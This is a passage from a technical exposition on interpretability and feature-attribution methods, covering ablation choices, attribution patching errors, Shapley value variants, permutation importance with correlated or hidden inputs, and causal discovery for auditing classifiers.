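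An ablation removes only what differs between the original value and the replacement, so it can miss any information the two share, even if that information isn't constant everywhere. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) preferred mean ablation for this reason in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, so each component had few connections. One task was to predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

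Gao and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in how the code had created the variable. Activation patching replaces a component's value on one prompt with its value on the other. Both prompts used the same variable name, so patching left information about the name in place and missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation did detect this part, because it replaces the value with an average over the training data, and that average doesn't contain the name. Good scores were easier to get with patching, but the circuits were less complete.

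Mean ablation is a weaker test than Gao and colleagues would like. If a component is irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training data should do no harm. In early experiments, their circuits did much worse on this stricter test than on mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an unnatural average should harm performance much more often than it helps. They also confirmed that ablating the circuit itself severely damaged performance.

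Different ablations sometimes give the same answer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The same group had the largest effect under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping values between inputs, although the size of the effect differed. Other papers report that the choice of ablation matters more. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. They cite Miller and colleagues, whose experiments on the name task showed that the ablation changed the score of a single circuit but did not compare methods.

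According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a component that seems responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. A simple check on the replacement value is to repeat the experiment with a second one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by using mean ablation after zero ablation. If the results disagree, the observer should work out which information each replacement leaves in place.

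### When gradient approximations to patching fail

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. If a is a component's current value, δ the change in that value and M the output score, then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the input. Suppose M(a) = a², and the observer changes a from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0.

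*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the largest part of the error is usually ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the slope changes as the component's value changes. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component itself, but Zhang and Wang found that the later layers matter much more. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

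Their reliability score is |δᵀHδ| / (2|estimated effect|). An estimate is probably accurate if its score is far below 1, but if the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. They recommend estimating every effect, computing this score and correcting only the unreliable estimates by adding ½δᵀHδ. For a², the correction adds exactly the missing 1. The correction takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation.

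For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. Seth and colleagues' toolkit uses a related approach by default, averaging the slope over several points between the two values.

The reliability score assumes that the output is smooth. If M(a) = max(0, a − ½), the slope and curvature are both 0 at a = 0, but changing a to 1 raises the output by ½. The estimate and the one-step correction are both 0, so neither reveals the error. Using five steps would give 0.4. Observers can look for such cases by directly patching a random sample of the components estimated to have little effect. Even a perfect estimate would miss whatever patching misses, including redundancy.

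### Scores that cancel

An average can look good even when an ablation badly disturbs individual cases. If a circuit recovers 50% of the score difference on half of the prompts and 150% on the other half, the average is 100%. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the name circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

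Such extreme values arise when the full model's score difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero. The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging the two percentages gives 100%, but dividing the average differences gives 70%. The observer should therefore look at the raw differences and the spread across cases as well as the average percentage.

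Effects can also cancel within a single case. In the XOR example, Y = 0 when A and B are both 1. If we compute Shapley values for this case by replacing absent inputs with 0, adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after B lowers the output from 1 to 0. These two effects average to 0, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, although flipping either input changes Y.

### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

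Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this weakness affects a whole class of methods. A feature attribution method gives each input a score φⱼ for its part in the output on one case, x. Many methods compare x with a baseline, which can be a single reference case or a distribution of cases. The theorem covers every method that has two properties:

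- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X follows the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from the baseline to x.

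The theorem concerns small changes to the input from its present value, x. Suppose someone wants to distinguish two possible behaviours in that range, such as the output staying the same and the output rising. Any test that uses only the attribution at x has a guaranteed rate of correct detections no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so it is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

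The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks can. Linear models are not rich enough, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem does not cover yes/no inputs, so the XOR case is a separate failure.

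The proof is short. If a model uses only input j, the two properties force every other input's score to be 0, so input j gets all of f(x) − E[f(X)]. This depends on the output at x and at the baseline, but not on what happens close to x. Suppose the input is now 0, the baseline is 1, and the range of interest extends 0.2 either way:

| Model | Output near 0 | Output at the baseline | Attribution at 0 |
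|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump | Equal to the input up to 0.2, then falls | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0 up to 0.2, then rises | 1 | −1 |

Flat and Hump have the same attribution but behave differently near 0. Flat and Ramp behave identically there but have different attributions. By choosing the output at the baseline, someone can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. ∎

The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution. Integrated Gradients gives an unused input a score of 0, and so does SHAP if it fills in missing inputs independently of the others. An exact nonzero score from these methods therefore proves that the model uses the input somewhere, as Ramp does. The theorem also covers only one case at a time. An observer who scored Hump with the input at 0.1 would get 0.1 and see that Hump is not flat.

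A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attribution fails in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the change and which inputs had the largest effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images, where each input was a single pixel.

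Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that observers define exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. To find out whether an input matters within a certain range, the observer tries random values in that range and checks whether the output changes. The number of queries depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose the range has width δ, the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and the observer wants to detect any change of at least ε. The output must then differ from the original over a stretch at least ε/L wide, so

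chance that n queries miss the change ≤ (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The paper's informal version uses 2ε instead of ε, which is too optimistic if the change peaks at the end of the range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 14 queries give at least a 95% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detection.

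## Inputs that are correlated with one another

When two inputs nearly always have the same value, records contain few cases that could show which of them a system uses. In the XOR example, the output is Y = A XOR B, and C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who knows B can work out A from Y, so the information A adds is whatever uncertainty about A remains for someone who knows C. If C is wrong with probability e, this is

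I(A;Y|B,C,D) = H(A|C) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| How often C is wrong | Bits that A adds to the other inputs | Rows in 1,000 where A and C differ | Records needed for a 95% chance of one such row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 100 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 10 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1 | 2,995 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

If the box is noise-free, one row in which A and C differ is enough to rule out one of A XOR B and C XOR B. If the box gave the wrong output 10% of the time, an observer who went by the majority of five such rows would choose the wrong input less than 1% of the time. But if C differs from A in only 1% of records, collecting five such rows takes about 500 records.

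If C is an exact copy of A, eight of the 16 combinations of inputs never occur, so full support fails and a score of 0 no longer shows that the box ignores an input. The box could output anything for those eight combinations, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the records. One of these rules ignores C, one ignores A, and the other 254 use both. The conditional test gives A and C a score of 0 and B a score of 1 bit. An observer who kept only the inputs with positive scores would be left with B, which on its own carries no information about Y.

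The observer can detect this problem without looking at any outputs. An input's score, I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ), can't exceed H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ), the uncertainty about the input that remains once all the others are known. In the original example, this limit is 0.469 bits for both A and C. A reaches the limit and C scores 0, so C's score is informative. For exact copies the limit is 0, so they score 0 whether or not the system depends on them. Checking only for correlated pairs can miss the problem, because several inputs can jointly determine another. If X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are fair and independent, no two of the three inputs are correlated, but any two determine the third.

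An observer can also test near-copies as a group. If the observer already knows B and D, A and C together add 1 bit of information about the output, which proves that the box uses at least one of them. To find out which, the observer has to run the box with A and C set to different values. Running all eight missing combinations completes the table and shows that the box uses A but not C.

### Impossible inputs

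Setting copies to different values has a cost, because it creates off-distribution inputs, meaning combinations that never occur in the system's normal data. Take the system

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in its data, like one patient's weight copied onto two forms. The output is then always x₁. If both weights are 70, the output is 70. But if the observer changes x₂ to 71 and leaves x₁ alone, the output falls to 65.

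By the definition of functional dependence, f depends on x₂, but on normal data, replacing the 5 with any other number would not change the output. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in *Relative Feature Importance*, in which two perfectly correlated inputs have no relation to the target. Adding their difference to a model doesn't affect its accuracy until someone breaks the correlation. Errors on the training data therefore can't determine a number like the 5, and a model may learn almost any value for it, although some training methods favour small ones.

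Permutation importance breaks the correlation because it shuffles one input at a time. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling an input raises the mean squared error on the fitted data by an average of

2β²σ²

where β is the input's coefficient and σ² its variance. The same formula applies to f if the target is its own output. Since f = 6x₁ − 5x₂, x₁ scores 72σ² and x₂ scores 50σ², although the variance of the output is only σ². The formula doesn't contain the correlation between the inputs, so the scores would be the same if x₁ and x₂ were independent.

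Copies that differ even slightly are much less of a problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The output of f then has a variance of 1.6 instead of 1, so the extra term already shows up in the records. If both inputs follow a bell curve, x₂ typically varies by about 0.14 for a given x₁. Changing x₂ by that much moves the output by 0.7 without creating an unusual case. A change of 1 would be about seven times the usual variation.

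### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

Researchers disagree about whether an analysis should use impossible inputs, and much of the argument concerns Shapley values. These require v(S), the average output when only the inputs in S keep their values from the case under study. The observer has to fill in the other inputs, and can do so in two ways:

- **Unconditionally.** Draw the missing inputs from their usual joint distribution, whatever the values of the inputs in S.
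- **Conditionally.** Draw them only from cases in which the inputs in S have the same values as in the case under study.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two on the system f = x₁, where both inputs are fair bits and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. For the case in which both are 1, the average outputs are:

| Inputs that keep their values | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
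| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling-in, fixing x₂ at 1 means that x₁ is also 1, so adding x₂ first raises the average output from ½ to 1. Adding it after x₁ changes nothing. The score of x₂ is the average of these two contributions, ¼, even though f ignores x₂. In general, its score is x₁/2 − ¼. With unconditional filling-in, x₂ always scores 0.

The rule that a Shapley value is 0 for an input that adds nothing to any group still holds here. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to v, not to f. Conditional filling-in makes v depend on x₂ even though f doesn't.

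The same calculation can be done for other systems whose two inputs are exact copies. For a case one unit above the mean, the scores are:

| System | Unconditional scores for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) | 6 and −5 | ½ and ½ |

All four systems give the same output on every case that can occur, so their conditional scores are the same. Their unconditional scores show how the rules differ.

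Conditional filling-in is also harder to carry out, because it requires estimates of conditional averages that are not simple to obtain (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). One approach is to assume that the inputs follow a bell curve. If two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and x₁ = 2, the observer draws x₂ from a bell curve with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. Another approach is to give more weight to recorded cases that resemble the present one on the inputs in S. Frye and colleagues propose two machine-learning methods in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). One trains a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing inputs, and the other trains a model to estimate v(S) directly.

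### The case for unconditional filling-in

Janzing and colleagues argue that the question is causal, because the observer wants to know what happens when someone sets some of the inputs. Filling in the other inputs unconditionally matches the do-operator, which leaves their usual distribution unchanged, including any correlations among them.

This matters when a score is used as evidence against someone. A hiring program that uses only lifting ability could get a nonzero conditional score for gender, because gender is correlated with lifting ability. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the program uses gender.

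Inputs that never occur today may also occur later. For example, a clerk might correct the patient's weight on one form but not the other. In the system above, an error of one kilogram in x₂ would change the output by five. König and colleagues accept that breaking correlations tests a model on unrealistic cases, but argue that it gives more insight into how the model works, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety.

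According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined its scores with conditional filling-in, but used unconditional filling-in as an approximation because it was easier to compute. They argue that the unconditional method is the correct one, and that changing the software to match the definition more closely is a mistake.

### The case against impossible inputs

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating correlated inputs as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, and they extend the SHAP approximation to handle dependence. Frye and colleagues object that filling in inputs unconditionally, without regard to the values of the inputs that are kept, combines parts of different cases. They illustrate this with a handwritten digit in which some pixels are kept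 and the rest come from other images. The results don't look like digits, and training a classifier on digits does not ensure that it responds sensibly to them.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to shuffling an input freely. A score that depends on how a model extrapolates may reflect an accident of training, such as the 5 in the example, that has never affected a decision. A dishonest developer could even change a model's scores without changing any real decision, by altering its output only on impossible inputs.

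Experiments can't settle the disagreement, because each side measures accuracy by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of filling-in on linear models, including models that predicted one smartphone measurement from three others, and found smaller errors with the unconditional kind. They defined an input's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, this is the unconditional Shapley value, so the result was almost guaranteed. Aas and colleagues likewise report that their method comes closer to the "true Shapley values", by which they mean the conditional ones.

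### Which question each answers

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between unconditional and conditional scores depends on the application. Unconditional scores are "true to the model", meaning that they give credit only to inputs the model uses. Conditional scores are "true to the data", because they respect the correlations among the inputs. A rejected loan applicant who asks which field on the form led to the rejection needs an answer that is true to the model. A biologist who wants to know which genes are involved in a blood cancer is using the model only to learn about the disease, so an answer that is true to the data is more useful. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that conditional scores identified more of the true underlying variables in an example of this kind.

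That paper also proposes a decomposition that unites the two. More simply, an observer can compute both scores and subtract the unconditional score from the conditional one. In the system f = x₁, the unused copy has an unconditional score of 0 and a conditional score of ¼ when both inputs are 1, so its entire conditional score comes from correlation.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the choice as an assumption that every study should report. Reporting it is useful because software may offer either version. The SHAP method for decision trees has a setting for each, and the two give different scores when inputs correlate. Citations for the two versions are not always reliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes both correctly but cites Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues for the unconditional version,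 although both groups argue for the conditional one.

When copies are exact, an observer can find out which inputs a box uses only by changing them, even if the changes create impossible cases. But reporting "the box depends on x₂" would be misleading without adding that this dependence has no effect on normal data. The observer should say whether the output changed in a case that could occur or only in one that could not. In the XOR example with an imperfect copy, flipping A alone creates a case that does occur, so this problem does not arise.

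### Conditional permutation

An observer can also avoid impossible inputs by shuffling an input only among cases that agree on all the others. König and colleagues call the resulting score conditional feature importance. If the target is the box's own output, A's score in the XOR example is the probability that two values drawn independently for the same C differ, or 2e(1 − e). Ordinary permutation importance gives A a score of 0.5 however good the copy is:

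| How often C is wrong | Ordinary permutation importance of A | Conditional importance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0 |

Conditional importance, like recorded data, can't show which of two identical inputs the box uses. If C is an exact copy of A, redrawing A from cases with the same C always gives the same value, so A scores 0 even though the box uses it. C also scores 0, because the box doesn't use it.

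An input that the box ignores always scores 0 under conditional permutation, but it can get a nonzero score under conditional Shapley values. Conditional permutation redraws only the tested input, so the output stays the same if the box ignores that input. Computing conditional Shapley values also involves fixing the tested input and redrawing the others to match it, so an unused input can affect the average output if it is correlated with them.

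Drawing realistic replacements is difficult when inputs are continuous or numerous. König and colleagues used model-X knockoffs, the imitation inputs described earlier, and mention shuffling within the leaves of a decision tree as an alternative. Borgonovo and colleagues propose knockoffs with a Gaussian transformation, a conditional version of permutation importance, and restricted designs for ALE plots, which add up the effects of small changes to an input. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Small changes alone don't prevent extrapolation when one input is an exact copy of another. In the example above, changing x₂ by just 0.01 creates an impossible case and moves the output by 0.05.

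### Relative feature importance

Ordinary and conditional permutation are the two extremes of a more general method. König and colleagues' relative feature importance lets the observer choose a set of variables, G, whose relationship with the tested input should survive the shuffling:

RFIⱼ(G) = average error with Xⱼ redrawn from P(Xⱼ | G) − original average error

The replacement must also be independent of the target and all the other inputs, given G. If G is empty, this is ordinary permutation importance, and if G contains all the other inputs, it is conditional importance. For any G, a score other than 0 proves that the box uses the input, because replacing an unused input can't change any output.

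A score of 0 is harder to interpret. The replacement values may not vary enough to change the output, or the output may change without affecting the measured error. König and colleagues also warn that a poorly fitted model may not use an input that is informative about the target, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the input is irrelevant in the data.

Comparing scores for different choices of G shows where an input's importance comes from. In the XOR example, A scores 0.5 when G is empty and 0.18 when G contains C. König and colleagues prove that if adding a variable to G changes the score, the tested input and that variable are statistically dependent, given whatever was already in G. The change doesn't prove that the box uses the added variable, and in this example the box doesn't use C.

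They demonstrate this on a simulated system in which X₁ affects the target by two routes, one through X₂ and then X₃, and the other through X₄. A linear model trained on 90,000 cases learned to add X₃ and X₄ and almost completely ignored X₁ and X₂. Ordinary permutation importance therefore found X₁ and X₂ irrelevant. Then they made the following comparisons:

- Putting X₁ in G lowered the importance of both X₃ and X₄, so both carry information related to X₁.
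- With X₂ already in G, adding X₁ made no further difference to X₃, so its link with X₁ runs entirely through X₂.
- With X₂ already in G, adding X₁ lowered the importance of X₄ further, so X₄ has a link with X₁ that X₂ doesn't account for.

Suppose X₁ is a protected attribute such as gender and X₂ is an acceptable reason for a decision, such as the ability to lift weights. An auditor might then accept the model's use of X₃ but question its use of X₄. G can also include variables that the model never receives, so the auditor can apply the same analysis to a program that has no gender field. The result then concerns what can be inferred about gender from the program's inputs, since the program still does not functionally depend on gender.

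### The attribution impossibility

Retraining a model can change which of two correlated inputs it relies on more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs by importance can then have all of these properties:

- **Faithful.** One input ranks above another whenever it has a higher score in the model.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
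- **Complete.** The ranking has no ties.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose one trained model gives x₁ the higher score and another gives it to x₂. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say x₁. A stable ranking must do the same for both models, but then it isn't faithful to the model that gives x₂ the higher score. ∎

The theorem assumes that two such models exist, and Caraker and colleagues offer several arguments that they do when inputs correlate. In one, two inputs play the same role in the data, so swapping them in any model gives an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. This argument doesn't use the correlation, so it also applies to two independent inputs of equal importance. Correlation matters in practice because it can make reversals common even when one input has a larger effect.

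The evidence is mixed on how common unstable rankings are. Caraker and colleagues report them in 68% of 77 public datasets. But for two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one of their tables lists a reversal rate of 48% and another lists 0. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, their basic formula predicts that a model will use one of two inputs with this correlation 5.26 times as often as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this can't show that the formula's assumptions hold for real models.

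The theorem doesn't limit what an observer can find out about a single system. A trained model is fixed, so a ranking of its inputs can be both faithful and complete if no two scores are equal. Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit based on SHAP is like a coin toss when a protected attribute correlates with another input of similar importance, because the result depends on the random seed used in training and not on the model's actual reliance on the attribute. But the seed also changes what the model relies on. If one version uses gender and another uses lifting ability, auditors who reach different conclusions about them can both be right. Auditors should therefore repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

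To fix this, they average the scores of many models, and they report that averaging 25 or more brings the rate of reversals below 1%. The averaged scores describe the training procedure rather than any single model. If half of the models use only x₁ and half use only x₂, the average gives the two inputs equal scores, even though the deployed model uses only one of them.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that conditional SHAP scores don't escape the impossibility if two inputs have equal effects. They didn't test this in their experiments, which used the software's "interventional" setting. That setting fills in inputs unconditionally, and they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly implement the conditional version. Their theory leaves out exact copies, for which the claim would be false. Exact copies always get equal conditional scores, so no two models can rank them in opposite orders.

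### How many interventions correlated inputs require

The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to tell which of two correlated inputs has the larger effect. Suppose the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise with variance σ². One coefficient is β + δ and the other is β − δ, but the observer doesn't know which is which. When the observer sets x₁, x₂ may still move with it, and ρ_post is the correlation that remains. The output then changes by β₁ + ρ_post β₂ per unit of x₁. The two possibilities differ by 2δ(1 − ρ_post), so the required number of samples is at least

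n ≥ (z_α + z_η)²σ² / [4δ²(1 − ρ_post)²]

where z_α and z_η depend on the error rates that the observer will accept. For coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, a noise variance of 1, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the bound is about 15,500 samples if ρ_post is 0.9. If ρ_post is 0, it is about 155.

If the observer can set each of the software's input fields separately, ρ_post is 0, however strongly the fields correlate in the records. Caraker and colleagues note that the number of samples needed then no longer depends on the original correlation. If the box is also noise-free, σ² is 0 and the bound disappears. A single paired toggle that raises x₁ by one unit and holds x₂ fixed then reveals β₁. The bound matters when setting one input also changes the other, as it would if the program calculated x₂ from x₁ before using either.

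## Inputs that cannot be observed or cannot be set

Real systems often have inputs that nobody records, such as a random seed or data left in memory by an earlier run. They also have inputs that an observer can record but not change. Both can lead to wrong conclusions about the inputs that remain. In the XOR example, the output is Y = A XOR B, C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, and D is noise. The table shows how many bits each recorded input adds to the other recorded inputs when one is missing:

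| Missing from the records | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | – | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |

Losing C does no harm, because the box doesn't use it. Losing A makes C look wired, and losing B makes A look irrelevant.

### When an unused input looks used

If nobody records A, C scores 0.531 bits, as much as B. Collecting more records doesn't help, because a different box that output B XOR C with random errors 10% of the time would produce the same records.

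Setting C distinguishes the two boxes. Suppose the observer sets B to 0 and C to 1, then runs the box 20 times while A varies as usual. A box that used C would output 1 about 18 times. The real box outputs 1 about 10 times, and it does the same when the observer sets C to 0, because setting C has no effect on A.

### When a used input looks unused

If B is hidden and takes a new random value in every run, interventions can also fail. A's average effect is still 0, and comparing pairs of runs doesn't help because the output changes in half of the pairs whether or not the observer flips A. No experiment can then distinguish this box from one that ignores its inputs and tosses a coin.

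The observer therefore has to replay the same B. If B comes from a random-number generator, fixing the seed is enough. If B is stored in the program's memory, the observer can save the program's state before the first run and restore it before the second. Flipping A then flips Y every time, and the observer doesn't need to know what B is.

If replaying is impossible, running the two cases in quick succession may work. If B changes between consecutive runs only 10% of the time, the output Y changes in 90% of the pairs in which the observer flips A and in 10% of the pairs in which A stays the same. Changing A also has a visible average effect if B is not a fair bit. For example, if B is 1 in 60% of runs, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that Y = 1 from 60% to 40%.

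### Testing for a missing input

To find out whether an input is missing, the observer holds every known input fixed, runs the box many times and measures the entropy that is left in the output:

leftover entropy at x = −Σ P(y | do(X = x)) log₂ P(y | do(X = x)), summing over the outputs y

Here X is all the known inputs together. In the XOR example, fixing A, C and D while B varies leaves 1 bit of entropy in the output, and fixing all four leaves 0.

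Let U be everything else that affects the output, including any random choices the box makes. Together, x and U determine the output, so no entropy remains once both are known. The leftover entropy therefore equals the information that U carries about the output when the known inputs are fixed at x.

Two runs with different outputs prove that some entropy is left. A hidden input that rarely changes the output takes many runs to detect, just as a known input with little influence takes many toggles. An observer who has only records can look for cases with the same recorded inputs but different outputs. Raskutti and colleagues recommend asking whether the output follows an exact rule in every case, because their proof that an input with a conditional score of 0 is unused relies on this.

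Leftover entropy can come from a hidden input or from randomness inside the box. Several checks help to separate them:

- **Reset the state.** Restart the program or restore a saved copy before each run. If the entropy disappears, the output depended on something that earlier runs had left behind.
- **Fix the seed.** If the entropy disappears, it came from the random-number generator. Some programs still vary with a fixed seed, for example because parallel processors add numbers in a different order each time.
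- **Look for patterns over time.** If each run makes a fresh, fair random choice between two outputs, the output changes about 50 times in 100 runs. If it follows a hidden bit that switches in 10% of runs, it changes about 10 times. The observer can also estimate the mutual information between the output and the previous output, or the time of day, and compare it with the estimate for shuffled runs.

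A hidden input that takes a new random value in every run leaves no such pattern, so these checks may not distinguish it from internal randomness. A hidden input can also change only once, as when a provider updates a model halfway through an experiment. If the observer made all the unchanged runs first, the effect of the update will look like an effect of the input the observer changed. Alternating changed and unchanged runs avoids this.

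A test can find no leftover entropy and still miss a hidden input that stayed the same throughout. If B stays 0, Y always equals A, and the observer would conclude that the box copies A. When B later changes to 1, the box will output the opposite of A. The date and the software version are typical inputs of this kind, so the test is worth repeating on another day or another machine.

A hidden input may also affect the output only at some settings of the known inputs. If Y = A AND B, where B is hidden, and the observer fixes A at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of B. The observer should therefore repeat the test at many settings. Even this won't reveal a hidden quantity that the program calculates from the known inputs, because that quantity can't vary while they are fixed.

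### Inputs that can be recorded but not set

An auditor may want to know whether a classifier depends on the shape of a bird's wings. The auditor can change any pixel in a photograph of the bird, but changing the shape of a wing without changing anything else is hard. Skin colour is much easier to edit. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's image-labelling service labelled "gun". After someone lightened the skin in the image, the label changed to "monocular".

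For such cases, Sani and colleagues use causal discovery, which infers causes from patterns of dependence in records. They assume that an image's true label affects its features, that the features can affect one another and together determine the pixels, and that the classifier's output is a function of the pixels. Because the records will rarely include every relevant feature, they use FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The method works as follows:

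1. Label each image with features that people can interpret, and record the classifier's output.
2. Start with a link between every pair of variables. Remove a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or given some set of the others.
3. Use the pattern of independences to mark the ends of the remaining links. The auditor adds one fact, which is that the output doesn't cause any feature of the image.
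4. Repeat the analysis on random resamples of the data and count how often each link to the output appears.

The links between a feature Z and the output have these meanings:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → output | Z is a cause of the output |
| Z ↔ output | Z is not a cause, but a hidden common cause affects both |
| Z ○→ output | Z may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the link |

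Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images containing circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the bars, and left the horizontal bars out of the recorded data. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were correlated with the output although the classifier didn't use them. FCI correctly marked this correlation as the result of a hidden common cause.

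FCI could rule out triangles as a cause because circles also made triangles more likely but had no connection with the bars. If triangles affected the output, circles would be correlated with the output too, and they were not. The output can't affect whether an image contains triangles, so the correlation between the two must come from a hidden common cause. FCI also correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause.

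In this method, a feature can be a cause of the output even if the system doesn't functionally depend on it, because the feature may act through other features. In the simulation, vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, so vertical bars would have been a cause of the output even if the classifier had responded only to horizontal ones.

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two classifiers trained on real images. One sorted birds into nine groups with 86.57% accuracy. For this one, they merged 312 yes/no attributes into 26 features, partly because some combinations of so many attributes would rarely or never occur. Across 50 resamples, FCI most often marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes.

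The other classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.55% accuracy. Three findings from the radiologists' reports were stable causes or possible causes: infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But nobody knows which features these two classifiers use, so the experiments can't confirm the method as the simulation did.

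Another weakness of the X-ray data is that the reports for the 120 images without pneumonia listed no findings, so every finding in the data belongs to a pneumonia patient. The outputs of any classifier that recognised the pneumonia images, by whatever means, would therefore correlate with the findings.

The method needs only recorded features and outputs, but it relies on strong assumptions. No feature may determine another, which rules out exact copies. The data must also satisfy faithfulness, meaning that whenever two variables are independent, the true causal graph has no link between them. The XOR example violates this because A and B both affect Y, yet each on its own is independent of Y. FCI would therefore remove both links in step 2, and the resulting graph would show nothing affecting the output.

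Even if the assumptions hold, the data may not rule out hidden common causes, in which case FCI reports only possible causes. It can help to know more about the system, such as which features can't cause one another.

### Inputs that are earlier states of the system

In a system that changes over time, the inputs to one part include the earlier states of the others. The observer can record these states but often can't set them. A simple test for dependence is to measure the mutual information between one part's past and another's present. Schreiber pointed out in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) that this measure can't distinguish information passed from one part to the other from information they share because of a common history or input.

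He proposed transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of a source X tells an observer about the present of a target Y, beyond what Y's own past already tells:

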